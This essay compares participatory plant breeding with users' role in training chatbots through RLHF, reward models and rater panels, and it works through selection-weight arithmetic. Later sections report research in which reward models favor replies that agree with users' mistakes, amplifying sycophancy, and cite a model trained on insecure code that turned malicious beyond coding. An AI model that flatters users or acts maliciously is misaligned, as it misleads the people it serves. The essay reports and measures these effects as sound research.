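# Does involving affected users change what a trained system ends up optimizing?

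## How breeders and AI developers choose what to improve

Every bred crop and every trained AI system reflects somebody's decision about what counts as better. A plant breeder may favor yield, early ripening or taste, and a chatbot developer may favor short, cautious or friendly answers. Participation means that affected users, the people who use the product or live with its results, have some part in that decision. Breeders have worked this way with farmers for decades. Ceccarelli and Grando's *Participatory plant breeding* found 254 publications on the practice, covering 36 years, 69 countries and 47 crops. AI developers, who took up participation later, now ask users and members of the public to rate answers, comment on rules and judge models.

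In barley trials that breeders ran in Syria, farmers looked over plots sown with different breeding lines and marked the ones worth growing again. Chatbot users make a similar choice when they see two answers to the same question and click on the better one. Neither group writes down a definition of "better". Specialists collect the choices and use them to decide what the next barley, or the next version of the chatbot, will be like. Objective specification means stating what counts as a better result in a form that selection or training can act on.

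Involving farmers or users in these choices may not change the outcome. The breeder might have kept the same lines without the farmers, and the company might have trained the same chatbot without the users. Participation could still be worthwhile, because it can make a decision legitimate (rightly made) or at least lead people to see it as legitimate. But getting people to accept a product more readily is different from building it toward a different goal, and organizers of participation often promise both.

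### The breeding cycle and where farmers enter it

Weltzien, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Technical and Institutional Issues in Participatory Plant Breeding*, reviewed 48 projects and described breeding as a five-stage cycle. The team first sets goals by deciding what kind of variety to breed, for which growers and with which qualities. It then creates variation, usually by crossing parents with complementary strengths. Next it selects, narrowing hundreds or thousands of plants down to perhaps 10 to 40 experimental varieties. It tests those in repeated trials, at more locations and on larger plots as the trials go on. Finally, it releases the best and gets seed to growers. *Diversity as a Plant Breeding Objective* estimates that selection takes five to ten cropping seasons and testing at least three more.

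Farmers can join at any of these stages, and the stage at which they join limits what they can change. A farmer who helps set goals can ask for early ripening before anyone makes a cross. A farmer who contributes a local variety as a parent adds its genes to the pool. During selection, farmers can keep plants that the breeder would have thrown away. By the testing stage, earlier decisions have already shaped the candidates, so a farmer who wants a trait that the breeder discarded years before will not find it in any plot. However, farmers' reactions in a trial can change the goals for the next round of crosses, and some projects begin with testing for that reason.

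In participatory varietal selection, farmers choose among finished or nearly finished varieties. Participatory plant breeding involves them earlier. *Development of a Worldwide Consortium on Evolutionary Participatory Breeding in Quinoa* (Murphy, Bazile and colleagues, 2016) defines it as breeding in which farmers take part in decisions throughout and score plants by their own criteria.

Varietal selection works only when a suitable variety already exists, as a project in western India that Weltzien and colleagues describe shows. Staff asked villagers what they valued in their local crops, then looked for existing varieties with similar features. Each participating farmer received seed of one new variety, usually a kilogram, and the farmers walked the fields together to compare results. They adopted a rice variety called Kalinga III directly from the trials. For maize, the staff could find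 no suitable variety to offer, so the project had to start a breeding program.

*Exploring the emergence of participatory plant breeding* (Colley, Dawson and colleagues, 2021) inventories 47 projects in Europe, the United States and Canada. It also gives an example of the fuller practice, in which the user's wishes shape the candidates themselves. An organic vegetable grower in Minnesota was frustrated that seed companies kept dropping the best sweet maize varieties. The grower defined the traits to aim for, and a university breeder supplied two starting populations. Each summer the team grew 100 families from each population, judged their quality together and kept the best 15 to 20. After five rounds they released a new variety, "Who Gets Kissed?".

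Weltzien and colleagues object to the two-way division because the line between finished and unfinished plant material blurs in practice, and because a project's goals and organization matter more than the material. They therefore use "participatory plant breeding" for the whole range, and their counts cover both practices. Their objection is fair as a description of projects, but when asking whether the breeding objective changed, it matters a good deal whether farmers saw the plants before or after the breeder had discarded most of them.

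Involving farmers early also does little if breeders don't have to act on what they say. Weltzien and colleagues distinguish three kinds of participation. In consultative participation, researchers ask farmers for information. In collaborative participation, the two share tasks along lines the researchers have set. In collegial participation, researchers support a program that farmers start and manage. They found the projects "overwhelmingly consultative", with farmers giving advice but having no real power to decide. A breeder who decentralizes the work by running trials in fifty villages may still make every choice alone, and Weltzien and colleagues do not count the use of farmers' land and labor as participation.

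### How human judgments train a language model

A language model begins by learning to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. That gives it broad ability, and also a tendency to reproduce whatever the writing contained, including its abuse and its errors. Developers then train it further toward answers people judge to be better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

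1. Raters compare or rank several answers from the model by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where several raters judged the same answers, developers combine their judgments, for example by majority.
3. Developers use these records, the preference data, to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

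The reward model usually rests on a simple formula. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores predict an even split between the two answers. A one-point lead for A predicts that raters will choose it in about 73 percent of comparisons, and a two-point lead in about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. It doesn't use the reasons for those choices, so if raters preferred the longer answer because it was more accurate, the reward model may learn to score accuracy, length, or a mixture of the two.

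In the last step, developers train the language model toward an estimate of what raters would choose. They commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the estimate is least reliable on text unlike anything the raters compared.

Other methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and use the same kind of comparisons to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The raters' task stays the same, and Coyne's analysis applies with little change. But developers no longer have a separate scoring model that they can inspect before it affects anything.

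Developers also train on written rules. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that sets out how its chatbot Claude should behave and what it should value. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses these principles during training to critique and revise its own responses. A language model can also rank responses in place of human raters, at far lower cost. An affected user who gets one sentence into such a document might influence every comparison it applies to, whereas a single rating is one record among a great many. But as Coyne observes, the model interprets the principles using word meanings it learned from its original training text, and the person who proposed a rule about "respect" may have meant something else by it. Companies have begun asking the public about such rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for example, draws on a survey of more than 1,000 people.

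Tests also influence development, although they don't change the model's parameters. OpenAI describes its written rules, the Model Spec, as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that measure how well models follow those rules. After a low score, developers may collect new data or release a different candidate. Field trials play the same role in breeding, where they don't change the plants but their results determine which ones people grow. Affected users who write the tests or judge the candidates can therefore influence the objective without contributing training examples, but only if developers act on the results.

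### What a rater's judgment is for

Coyne argues that developers seldom say who is right when a rater marks an answer as harmless but the company's own staff think it is harmful, because they have not decided what raters are there to do. He distinguishes three possible roles for raters.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case, so a rater's disagreement with the designers counts as a mistake. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project is a clear example. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject rater candidates who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time.

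Raters can instead supply evidence. They may know something the designers do not, which gives the designers reason to change their minds. The evidence may concern a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or a community's views, such as whether its members find a word offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work in this category. The company let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not screen them for agreement.

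Finally, raters can have authority. The developer then has a reason to follow their verdict because of who they are, whether or not the developer thinks it is wise, much as people have a reason to follow a legislature's vote. A single rater lacks this authority, but Coyne thinks a group might gain it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their verdict.

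Each role calls for a different process. Coyne draws these consequences:

| Role of raters | Whom to choose | How to check their work | How to combine disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own answers, or by agreement among raters | Majority answer usually suffices; dissent is noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement among raters | Majority answer usually suffices |
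| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement with the designers or among raters | Keep the proportions, since the spread of opinion is the finding |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Not by agreement with the designers or among raters | By a rule that is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

The wording of the task also affects what kind of judgment raters give. When asked "Which answer best fits company policy?", they extend the policy to a new case. When asked "Would most people find this offensive?", they provide evidence of what most people think, and when asked "Should the system be able to produce this?", they do something closer to voting. Coyne finds that many real instructions leave raters to guess which is wanted. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful,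 and harmless", but were not told by whose standard.

These roles largely determine whether participation can change an objective. Under the extension role, it can do so only by accident, because the process removes any disagreement with the designers that it finds. A more varied group of raters therefore leads to more screening but much the same objective. Under the evidence role, the objective can change as far as the designers are willing to learn, and under the authority role, it can change against their wishes.

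Mixing a panel's roles can defeat its purpose. A company that recruits a representative public panel and then drops the members who disagree with its staff has kept the decision for itself. If it also tells the public that the panel decided, it appears to hand over responsibility that it still holds, which Coyne compares to laundering. Some mixtures do work, though. We obey juries partly because they tend to find the truth and partly because of how courts select them, and a panel of raters might likewise provide both evidence and authority.

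Coyne would give raters authority only over questions such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won a disputed election, where even declining to answer has political consequences. On medical doses, he would treat raters' judgments as evidence. He would let a company choose its chatbot's tone, since the product is the company's own and no independent fact settles the matter. There is also a case for leaving more decisions to the company than advocates of democratic AI would like, because it is harder to say who is responsible for any harm when a panel decides.

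One doubt about giving users the more ambitious roles is whether their judgments are reliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports experiments on two sets of ratings in which removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Verdicts that depend so heavily on which raters are included are weak evidence, and they would also make a poor vote. Filtering out inconsistent raters may not be a good remedy, because it also changes whose judgments count.

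The other doubt is about the company's power, since it recruits the raters, writes their questions and can ignore their answers. Coyne replies that a company could set up an independent panel and keep its distance, as governments do with independent agencies. It could, but the panel would still be advisory unless something bound the company to its verdict. Breeding has had a similar problem. In *Fostering Farmer First Methodological Innovation*, Ashby blames the disappointing record of farmer-participation reforms on research bureaucracies that never became accountable for meeting the needs of the poor.

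### Better products and more powerful farmers

Breeders have long argued over a similar question in other terms. Weltzien and colleagues call participation functional when it aims at a better product. They call it empowering when it builds farmers' skills and moves decisions to them, including the choice of goals and the last word on the result. Of 40 programs whose goals they could classify, 31 aimed at higher productivity and 27 at more efficient research, mostly by learning what farmers look for. Only three aimed mainly at helping farmers learn. (A program could have more than one main goal.)

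Functional participation closely matches Coyne's evidence role, in which the breeder asks what farmers need in order to breed it. Empowerment overlaps with Coyne's authority role but also includes teaching people skills they can use on their own, which none of Coyne's roles cover. A project in Honduras, for example, taught farmers to control pollination in their own maize, which they could keep doing without the researchers. Rating chatbot answers does not teach people how to train a chatbot. Extension resembles an arrangement in which farmers supply land and labor for somebody else's plan, which Weltzien and colleagues refuse to call participation. By that standard, much of the paid rating used to train today's models is contract work rather than participation.

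A functional aim does not make a change of objective less likely. A breeder who only wants farmers to adopt the variety may rewrite the whole list of target traits after listening to them for one season. A program devoted to empowerment may teach farmers useful skills without changing which variety it releases. In their study of a breeding project in West Africa, Jones and Weltzien (2014) judged process and outcome separately. They asked whether the process was consultative, collaborative or collegial, and whether it had met practical goals, empowered the participants or manipulated them. Someone judging an AI company's public panel could reasonably start with the same two questions.

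### Where the comparison is weak

When a farmer picks a barley line, the breeder can sow seed from it, and the next crop will largely resemble what the farmer saw, though some of what the farmer admired came from the soil and the weather. When a user picks a chatbot's answer, developers use that choice to adjust a reward model, then use the reward model to adjust the language model. The finished system writes new answers that no rater ever compared. Developers therefore have to show by experiment that the user's choice is reflected in those answers, whereas breeders can trace a farmer's choice through the seed.

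Farmers can also reject a new variety and plant the old one if they have seed for it. Weltzien and colleagues cite an estimate that local sources provide at least 80 percent of farmers worldwide with most of their seed. Breeders who misjudge the objective find out when farmers don't grow their variety. But seed saved from hybrids does not reliably produce the same crop, which is one reason some of the projects that Colley and colleagues studied set out to breed alternatives. Other growers, of sweet maize in the United States and potatoes in the Netherlands, did not want to produce their own seed. Chatbot users usually have less freedom to reject a new version. They can switch to a competitor, but unless they run a copy of the model themselves, they cannot keep the old version once the company withdraws it. Patients whose clinic uses a model to sort messages cannot switch to a different one.

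The last difference, and the hardest to get around, is that a breeder can release several varieties, while a single chatbot may serve everyone who opens it. If farmers on dry hillsides and farmers in irrigated valleys want different things, each group can have its own variety. Weltzien and colleagues found that farmers often wanted several anyway, for different fields and markets. A chatbot's developer can let it behave differently for different people, but somebody must then write the rule for who gets which behavior. Coyne proposes training for tone, accuracy and offensiveness through separate processes, each with its own kind of rater, but somebody must still decide how much each should count.

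## How to measure whether the objective changed

When a breeding project reports that farmers reshaped its program, the claim may mean that farmers asked for traits the breeder had not considered, that the breeder changed the selection formula, that the new variety grows differently, or that farm families became better off. A company that advertises a chatbot "shaped by its users" could mean the equivalent of any of these. Anyone judging such a claim should first ask what changed.

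| Where to look | Breeding | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| What people say they want | Farmers' answers about which traits matter | Users' survey answers and proposed rules |
| The formal objective | The weight the breeder gives each trait | The reward model or the written rules |
| The behavior of the result | How the new variety yields, ripens and stands | How the trained model answers |
| Outcomes for those affected | Harvests, income, meals | Whether people got help that served them |

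A change in one row may not lead to a change in the next. Farmers may ask for more straw, but the breeder may leave straw out of the formula. Even if the breeder includes it, the next variety will have short straw if every candidate does. And a family with no animals to feed will benefit little from a variety with plenty of straw.

Japanese dairy farming has unusually good records on this. From 1995, an official index recommended weights of roughly 0.7 for milk production and 0.3 for conformation (the build of a cow's legs, teats and body). In *Selection on milk production and conformation traits during the last two decades*, Togashi, Osawa and colleagues (2018) calculated the weights implied by the bulls and cows that people chose to breed from. For 1993 to 2012, these were 0.73 and 0.27, close to the official figures. But the national herd's genetic gains implied weights of 0.56 and 0.44.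 Milk production improved less than expected from the choice of parents, perhaps because high-yielding cows tend to be slightly less fertile.

The official weights closely match the breeders' choices partly because the choices are averaged over two different periods. In the first 11 years, the choices implied weights of 0.87 for milk and 0.13 for conformation. In the next nine, they implied 0.52 and 0.48. The breeders changed their objective a great deal while the official weights hardly changed.

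### Working back from the picks to the objective

A farmer's picks are the best evidence of the farmer's objective. The simplest measure is the selection differential, S, the average of a trait among the selected plants minus its average among all candidates. If the candidates average 90 centimeters in height and the farmer's picks average 100, S is 10 centimeters. Dividing S by the trait's standard deviation puts height, yield and ripening date on a common scale.

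S describes the choice. The effect on the next generation, the response R, also depends on inheritance:

R = h²S

The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents can pass on. If heritability is 0.3 and the picked plants are 10 centimeters taller than average, the next generation should be about 3 centimeters taller. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, stresses that researchers can study selection and inheritance separately. Measuring only the next crop could miss a strong preference for a trait that plants hardly pass on, while measuring only the picks would overstate how much the crop will change.

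Correlated traits cause a harder problem. If taller plants also tend to yield more, a breeder who selects only for yield will end up with taller plants. The differential for height will be positive even though the breeder ignored height.

Separating the two requires P, the covariance matrix, which records how much each trait varies among the candidates and how strongly each pair of traits varies together. Suppose a selector ranks plants by a weighted sum of their traits, with weights b. Each trait's differential then has a direct part, from its own weight, and an indirect part, from the weights on traits that vary along with it. In matrix form, S = Pb. Solving for the weights gives

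b = P⁻¹S

Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, derives the same formula for the implied weights by regression. For each plant, w is its chance of being picked divided by the average chance. The mean of a trait z among the picked plants is the average of wz over all plants. Since w averages 1, the difference between that mean and the overall mean of z is S = Cov(w, z). The implied weights are the coefficients from a regression of w on all the traits, so each one measures how the chance of selection changes with one trait when the others stay the same.

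Take two standardized traits, yield and height, that correlate at 0.5. The equations are

S(yield) = b(yield) + 0.5 × b(height)

S(height) = 0.5 × b(yield) + b(height)

A breeder and a farmer select from the same plots, with these results:

| | S, yield | S, height | Implied weight, yield | Implied weight, height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeder | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Farmer | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

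Both sets of picks yield 0.8 standard deviations above average, so comparing yields alone would show no difference. But the breeder selected only for yield, and the extra height was a side effect, while the farmer gave height two-fifths of the total weight.

Only the ratios between weights can be compared across selectors, because a farmer who keeps one plant in fifty will have larger differentials on every valued trait than one who keeps one in five, even if both want the same kind of plant. The easiest remedy is to have everyone select the same number of plants.

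When traits are more strongly correlated, a differential can have the wrong sign. Holsinger gives figures for 94 bugs that a researcher collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive. The survivors' thoraxes were slightly smaller than average (S = −0.06 standard deviations), yet the implied weight on thorax size was strongly positive (0.58). Bugs with large thoraxes tended to have long wings, and long-winged bugs were much more likely to die. Among bugs with wings of the same length, those with larger thoraxes were more likely to survive.

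*Retrospective index weights used in multiple trait selection* (1991) applied the method to maize breeders' own choices. A team of breeders picked lines by judgment, and the researchers then calculated the weights behind the picks. When they applied these weights to independent data, 78 percent of the lines the breeders had chosen also had the highest index values, so a weighted sum captured most, but not all, of how the breeders chose. The traits' order of importance also differed between two sets of populations grown at different locations. In one set, resistance to stalk breakage came second after yield, and in the other it came fourth, behind grain moisture and barren plants. The researchers had measured more traits in the second set, and the candidates were different, so the shift does not show that the breeders changed their minds.

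### Weights, wishes and what the formula misses

The same formula can also calculate the weights that would produce the gains people want. *Combining genomic prediction and multi-trait indices through stochastic simulations* compares two ways of using the numbers 0.70 (for grain yield), −0.15 and 0.15. One simulated program uses them as weights, while another uses them as desired gains and converts them into weights based on the correlations among the traits.

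The distinction matters when an organizer turns farmers' stated wishes into a formula. Suppose the farmer in the example asks for gains of 0.8 in yield and 0.7 in height. The right weights for those gains are 0.6 and 0.4. If the breeder enters 0.8 and 0.7 as the weights, the expected gains are in the proportion 1.15 to 1.10, so height improves almost as much as yield. An interviewer should therefore find out whether "height matters nearly as much as yield" describes the crop the farmer hopes for or the trade-off the farmer would accept between two plants.

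Implied weights can also mislead, most often because researchers didn't measure something that influenced the choice. If farmers choose plants for their straw and researchers record only height, the preference for straw will show up as a weight on height. Svensson describes how Malte Andersson avoided this problem in an experiment on widowbirds. Males with long tails might win more mates because females like long tails, or because healthy males both grow long tails and win mates. Andersson cut some tails and glued extra length onto others, and the males with lengthened tails won more mates. Chatbot developers can run a similar test by rewriting an answer so that only its length or tone changes. Plant breeders usually can't change the straw alone, so they have to ask farmers why they chose a plant and then measure the traits they mention.

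Strong correlations between traits also magnify errors, a problem that *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* raised soon after biologists adopted the method. In the example, an error of 0.1 in the farmer's differential for height changes the implied weight on height by 0.13. If yield and height correlated at 0.95 rather than 0.5, the same error would change it by more than 1, which is larger than any weight in the table. When traits are that strongly correlated, the data cannot show which one the selector cared about.

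The basic formula also assumes that more of a trait is always better or always worse. If a farmer rejects both dwarf plants and very tall ones, the differential and implied weight for height may both be zero, even though the farmer cares about height. The regression that Svensson reviews handles this by adding squared terms, which detect a preference for the middle, and products of traits, which detect a preference for certain combinations, but both additions require more data.

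### The same calculation for a trained model

For a language model, the candidates are all the answers that the starting model might give to a prompt, and training selects among them by reward. Training also penalizes moving away from the starting model, with strength β. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact solution to this training problem, in which each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A small β gives high-reward answers a large advantage.

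The rescaled multiplier averages 1 across the starting model's answers, so it plays the same part as w in the field trial. The average of any feature f of the answers, such as length or agreement with the user, therefore changes by Cov(w, f). When reward/β is small, e^(reward/β) is close to 1 + reward/β, and the result simplifies to

change in average f ≈ Cov(f, reward) / β

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove both the exact and the approximate version. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.)

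An analyst can therefore recover the weights as before, from the shifts in several features and the covariances of those features among the starting model's answers. Suppose accuracy and length correlate at 0.5, and training raises accuracy by 0.08 standard deviations and length by 0.07. The arithmetic from the farmer's case shows that the reward weighted accuracy and length in the proportion 6 to 4. If length had risen by only 0.04, the reward would have given it no weight, and answers would have grown longer only because accurate answers tend to be longer. The analyst doesn't need to know β, which scales all the weights equally, but must calculate the covariances among answers to the same prompt and then average them over prompts, because recipes run longer than greetings regardless of selection.

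The two cases match because both are instances of the Price equation, a general formula for how an average changes. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it in this form, with z here for the trait:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance term measures changes in how common each candidate is. The other term is the average change in the candidates themselves, weighted by w. In idealized training this term is zero, because training changes how probable an answer is without changing its wording. In breeding it is nonzero, because the offspring of exceptional plants fall back toward the average. If they keep a fraction h² of their parents' advantage, the term equals −(1 − h²)S, and the total change is R = h²S. Frank describes the equation as a notation for splitting up change, so the match justifies using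 the same arithmetic for breeding and training but does not show that they work by similar mechanisms.

The first-order approximation fails when training optimizes strongly for reward (low β), because a few answers with very high rewards then dominate. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. Every correction earns a reward of 1. A tenth of the agreeing answers earn 5 and the rest earn 0, so they average only 0.5. With β at 10, training lowers the share of agreeing answers from 50 to about 49 percent. With β at 1, it raises that share to about 85 percent. The exact formula still holds there, but a prediction based on average rewards would get the direction of the change wrong.

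If a feature is the same in all of the starting model's answers, reweighting those answers cannot change its average. So when a feature's average does not change, the raters may have been indifferent to the feature, or they may never have seen answers that differed in it.

Actual training also only approximates the ideal solution, and adjusting a network's parameters for one set of prompts can change its behavior on unrelated ones. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) cites a model that other researchers trained to write insecure code, which then behaved maliciously far outside coding. Nobody could have predicted this from covariances calculated on coding prompts. The numbers developers watch during training can also mislead. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes experiments with direct preference optimization in which models got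 better at separating preferred from rejected answers without a matching improvement in the answers they wrote. This happened when all the training pairs came from a single pair of models, whose answers differed systematically in ways besides quality.

Still, the direction of the covariance is informative in practice. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then drew several new replies per question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common on the others. A developer can run a test like this on a reward model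 built from users' ratings before using it for training.

### Describing in words what ratings reward

Calculating weights requires a list of traits. Breeders have one, but chatbot answers can differ in thousands of ways. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume the student likes small classes and the liberal arts, but a statistical model could explain the choice just as well by a preference for names early in the alphabet.

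Several recent methods build the list from the data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) condensed preference data into written principles that people could inspect for bias. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, went further by separating what a dataset could reveal from what the raters preferred. They trained a small neural network on the differences between paired answers to describe each pair with about four of 32 features. A language model then put each feature into words, such as "uses emojis". These features, found without using the raters' choices, are the dataset's measurable preferences, meaning the differences on which raters could base a choice. Regressing the raters' choices on each feature, with length held constant, then gives the expressed preferences.

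The features achieved 67 percent of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also had written explanations from some raters, which the method never used. A rater's explanation matched at least one of the features active in that pair 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features. The reasons people give for their choices therefore overlap a good deal, but far from completely, with what those choices imply.

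The method turned up large differences between datasets. The figures below are changes in an answer's predicted chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Where the choices came from | Some expressed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots | Refusing a request −31; headings, lists and bold type +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless answers | Going along with violent or illegal requests −14 |
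| PRISM | People invited to discuss values and contested topics | Declining to give an opinion −14; asserting definite opinions −8 |
| Community Alignment | People given the same instruction as in PRISM | Practical steps over advice on mindset +17; stressing sustainability −34 |
| Reddit | Forum users | Slang and informal language +7 |

Developers often train on mixtures of preference datasets. A mixture of LMArena and HH-RLHF would reward a model both for complying with dangerous requests and for refusing them, and whether it learned to comply or refuse would depend partly on how much of each dataset the developer included.

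The preferences that raters express depend heavily on the answers they are offered, as PRISM and Community Alignment show. Their raters had identical instructions, but PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt with instructions to make their values diverse, and those answers differed more in substance. Someone who compared only the expressed preferences might conclude that the two groups cared about different things, when the organizers had offered them different choices. *DSPA* (2026) similarly found that the features separating preferred from rejected answers mostly concerned tone, hedging and other conversational habits, and that fewer of them concerned content than in a random sample of features.

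The sustainability figure shows the risk of reading implied weights as people's values. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves at the political center or left, so they seem unlikely to dislike environmental protection. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the answers had brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. A model trained on these choices might still learn to avoid the subject even where it is relevant. The regression is therefore a better guide to what a model may learn than to what the raters wanted.

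Raters can help close that gap. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people, in ordinary language, the conclusions a model had drawn from their choices and let them correct any that were wrong. In experiments with about 450 people each, on moral dilemmas and on films, restricting the model to named dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and adding people's corrections could improve them further. Participants also preferred the resulting descriptions of themselves. A public panel could check the weights implied by its own choices in the same way before a developer trains on them. But the method is weakest for chatbot answers, where chatbot developers need it most. Its named dimensions covered only 6 percent of the variation among those answers, compared with 14 to 17 percent among dilemmas, films and wines.

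Researchers can also test whether changing the data changes the model's behavior. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which people had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the edited data chose the safe answer in 46 percent of test cases, up from 9 percent, and did about as well as before on other tests. Bhalla and colleagues examined the trained model's own answers. They wrote a trait such as formality or overconfidence into 5 percent of the training examples, and the model displayed it, though how often depended on the test questions. A small share of the data can therefore change behavior when it consistently favors one kind of answer. However, the other 95 percent was not written to oppose these traits, and a preference that other examples contradict might need a much larger share.

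### A minimum comparison

An organizer who wants to know whether participation changed the objective needs the same candidates, two groups of selectors and a repeat.

One group should be affected users, and the other should be whoever would have decided without them, usually the breeder or the company's own raters. Both groups must make the same number of selections from the same plots or pairs of answers, without seeing each other's choices. The candidates should vary in the traits users are likely to care about, which the organizer can learn by asking them beforehand. Someone other than the selectors should measure those traits. The organizer then calculates differentials and implied weights for each group. If the relative weights differ between the groups, they were selecting for different things, even if their results were the same on a trait everybody watches, such as yield.

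The repeat is the step organizers are most likely to skip. The same people choose again, from a second planting of the same lines or from the same answers in a new order, and the organizer recalculates the weights. Suppose the farmers' weight on height was first 0.4 and the breeder's was 0. If the farmers' weight is 0.35 the second time, the gap between the groups is far larger than the farmers' own inconsistency. If it is 0.05, there is little reason to think the groups differ.

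After years of relying on single measurements, biologists learned that these may overstate the strength of selection. Svensson reports that the average strength of selection on a trait was 0.16 in standardized units across thousands of estimates from wild populations. A smaller set of studies that repeated their measurements over time suggested that the true average might be as low as 0.05.

To claim that the trained model changed as well, a developer has to train one model on each group's choices and a third on one group's repeated choices, using the same starting model and settings for all three. The developer then gives the models the same new prompts and compares the average of each feature in their responses. The difference between the two models trained on the same people's choices shows how much variation to expect from inconsistent raters and the randomness of training. The difference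 between the two groups' models has to be larger than that.

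## Whether farmers select for different traits than breeders

Several breeding projects have let farmers and professional breeders choose from the same plants. The trials only partly support what advocates of participation usually conclude, that farmers want different things. Ceccarelli, in *Participatory Plant Breeding and its challenges*, writes that farmers name yield as their most important criterion but also select for several other traits, which vary with the environment. In the trials, farmers and breeders nearly always both wanted a high yield, and moving to a drier field could change a breeder's preferences as much as a farmer's. They disagreed most clearly over traits that people notice after the harvest, when they cook the grain, sell it or feed the straw to animals.

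### Both sides wanted yield

For *A methodological study on participatory barley breeding I. Selection phase* (2000), Ceccarelli, Grando and colleagues planted 208 kinds of barley at two research stations and on nine farms in Syria. The farmers managed the plots on their own land, except for the sowing. One breeder selected by eye at all eleven locations. Each farmer selected on their own farm and at both stations, and a group of neighbors also selected on five of the farms.

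The breeder and the farmers used much the same criteria. They most often chose barley for its large kernels, its yield of grain and total plant matter, and its height, especially where conditions were harsh. The farmers' picks yielded at least as much as the breeder's. Ceccarelli's slides reprint the figures for nine sites, and the difference was statistically significant only at Al Bab. The average barley there yielded 0.4 tonnes per hectare, compared with 0.5 for the breeder's picks and 0.7 for the farmers'.

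The farmers were also much more selective. On their own fields they kept about a tenth as many entries as the breeder did. If both judged yield perfectly, keeping one entry in fifty instead of one in five would put the picks about 1.7 times as far above the average. At Ibbin, the farmers' picks beat the site average by 1.4 tonnes and the breeder's picks beat it by 0.8, which is close to that ratio. Stricter selection could therefore explain the farmers' advantage.

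Luck may have helped both the breeder and the farmers, because each entry had only one plot per site. Better soil in a plot would make the entry look better to a selector and also yield more. *A methodological study on participatory barley breeding II. Response to selection* (Ceccarelli, Grando and colleagues, 2003) later tested the selections and found that, where yields differed significantly, the breeder had selected better on the research station and the farmers had selected better in their own fields.

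In Jordan, farmers' scores for barley rose with grain yield at every location, while breeders' scores did so only at some. *Efficiency of farmers' selection in a participatory barley breeding programme in Jordan* concludes that farmers were at least as good as breeders, and usually better, at finding high-yielding barley suited to each place. It suggests this may be because the breeders were choosing for the whole region they served, and the farmers for their own locality. If so, the breeders may have judged yield well for the region as a whole.

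The largest gains come from Rwanda. Sperling, Loevinsohn and Ntabomvura (1993), in *Rethinking the Farmer's Role in Plant Breeding*, describe how local bean experts, mostly women, came to a research station to choose beans for their own plots. They looked over 15 varieties for two to four seasons before the usual farm trials. In a later chapter, Sperling (1996), in *Results, methods and institutional issues in participatory selection*, reports that their choices produced up to 38 percent more than the farmers' own bean mixtures, while the breeders' choices brought no significant gain or did worse than the mixtures. Ceccarelli's slides give the results by season:

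| Season | Who chose the beans | Trials in which they beat the local mixture | Change in yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 1986 – Jan 1987 | Breeders | 51% | −6.7%* |
| Sept 1987 – Jan 1988 | Breeders | 50% | 2.6%, gain or loss unclear |
| Feb – July 1988 | Breeders | 50% | −7.6%* |
| Sept 1988 – Jan 1989 | Farmers | 73% | +3.9% |
| Feb – July 1989 | Farmers | 89% | +33.4%* |
| Sept 1989 – Jan 1990 | Farmers | 64% | +12.9% |
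| Feb – July 1990 | Farmers | 83% | +38.0%* |

(Asterisks mark statistically significant changes. The slides print the breeders' figures without signs, but Sperling calls the breeders' results negative or insignificant, so the two significant ones are almost certainly losses.)

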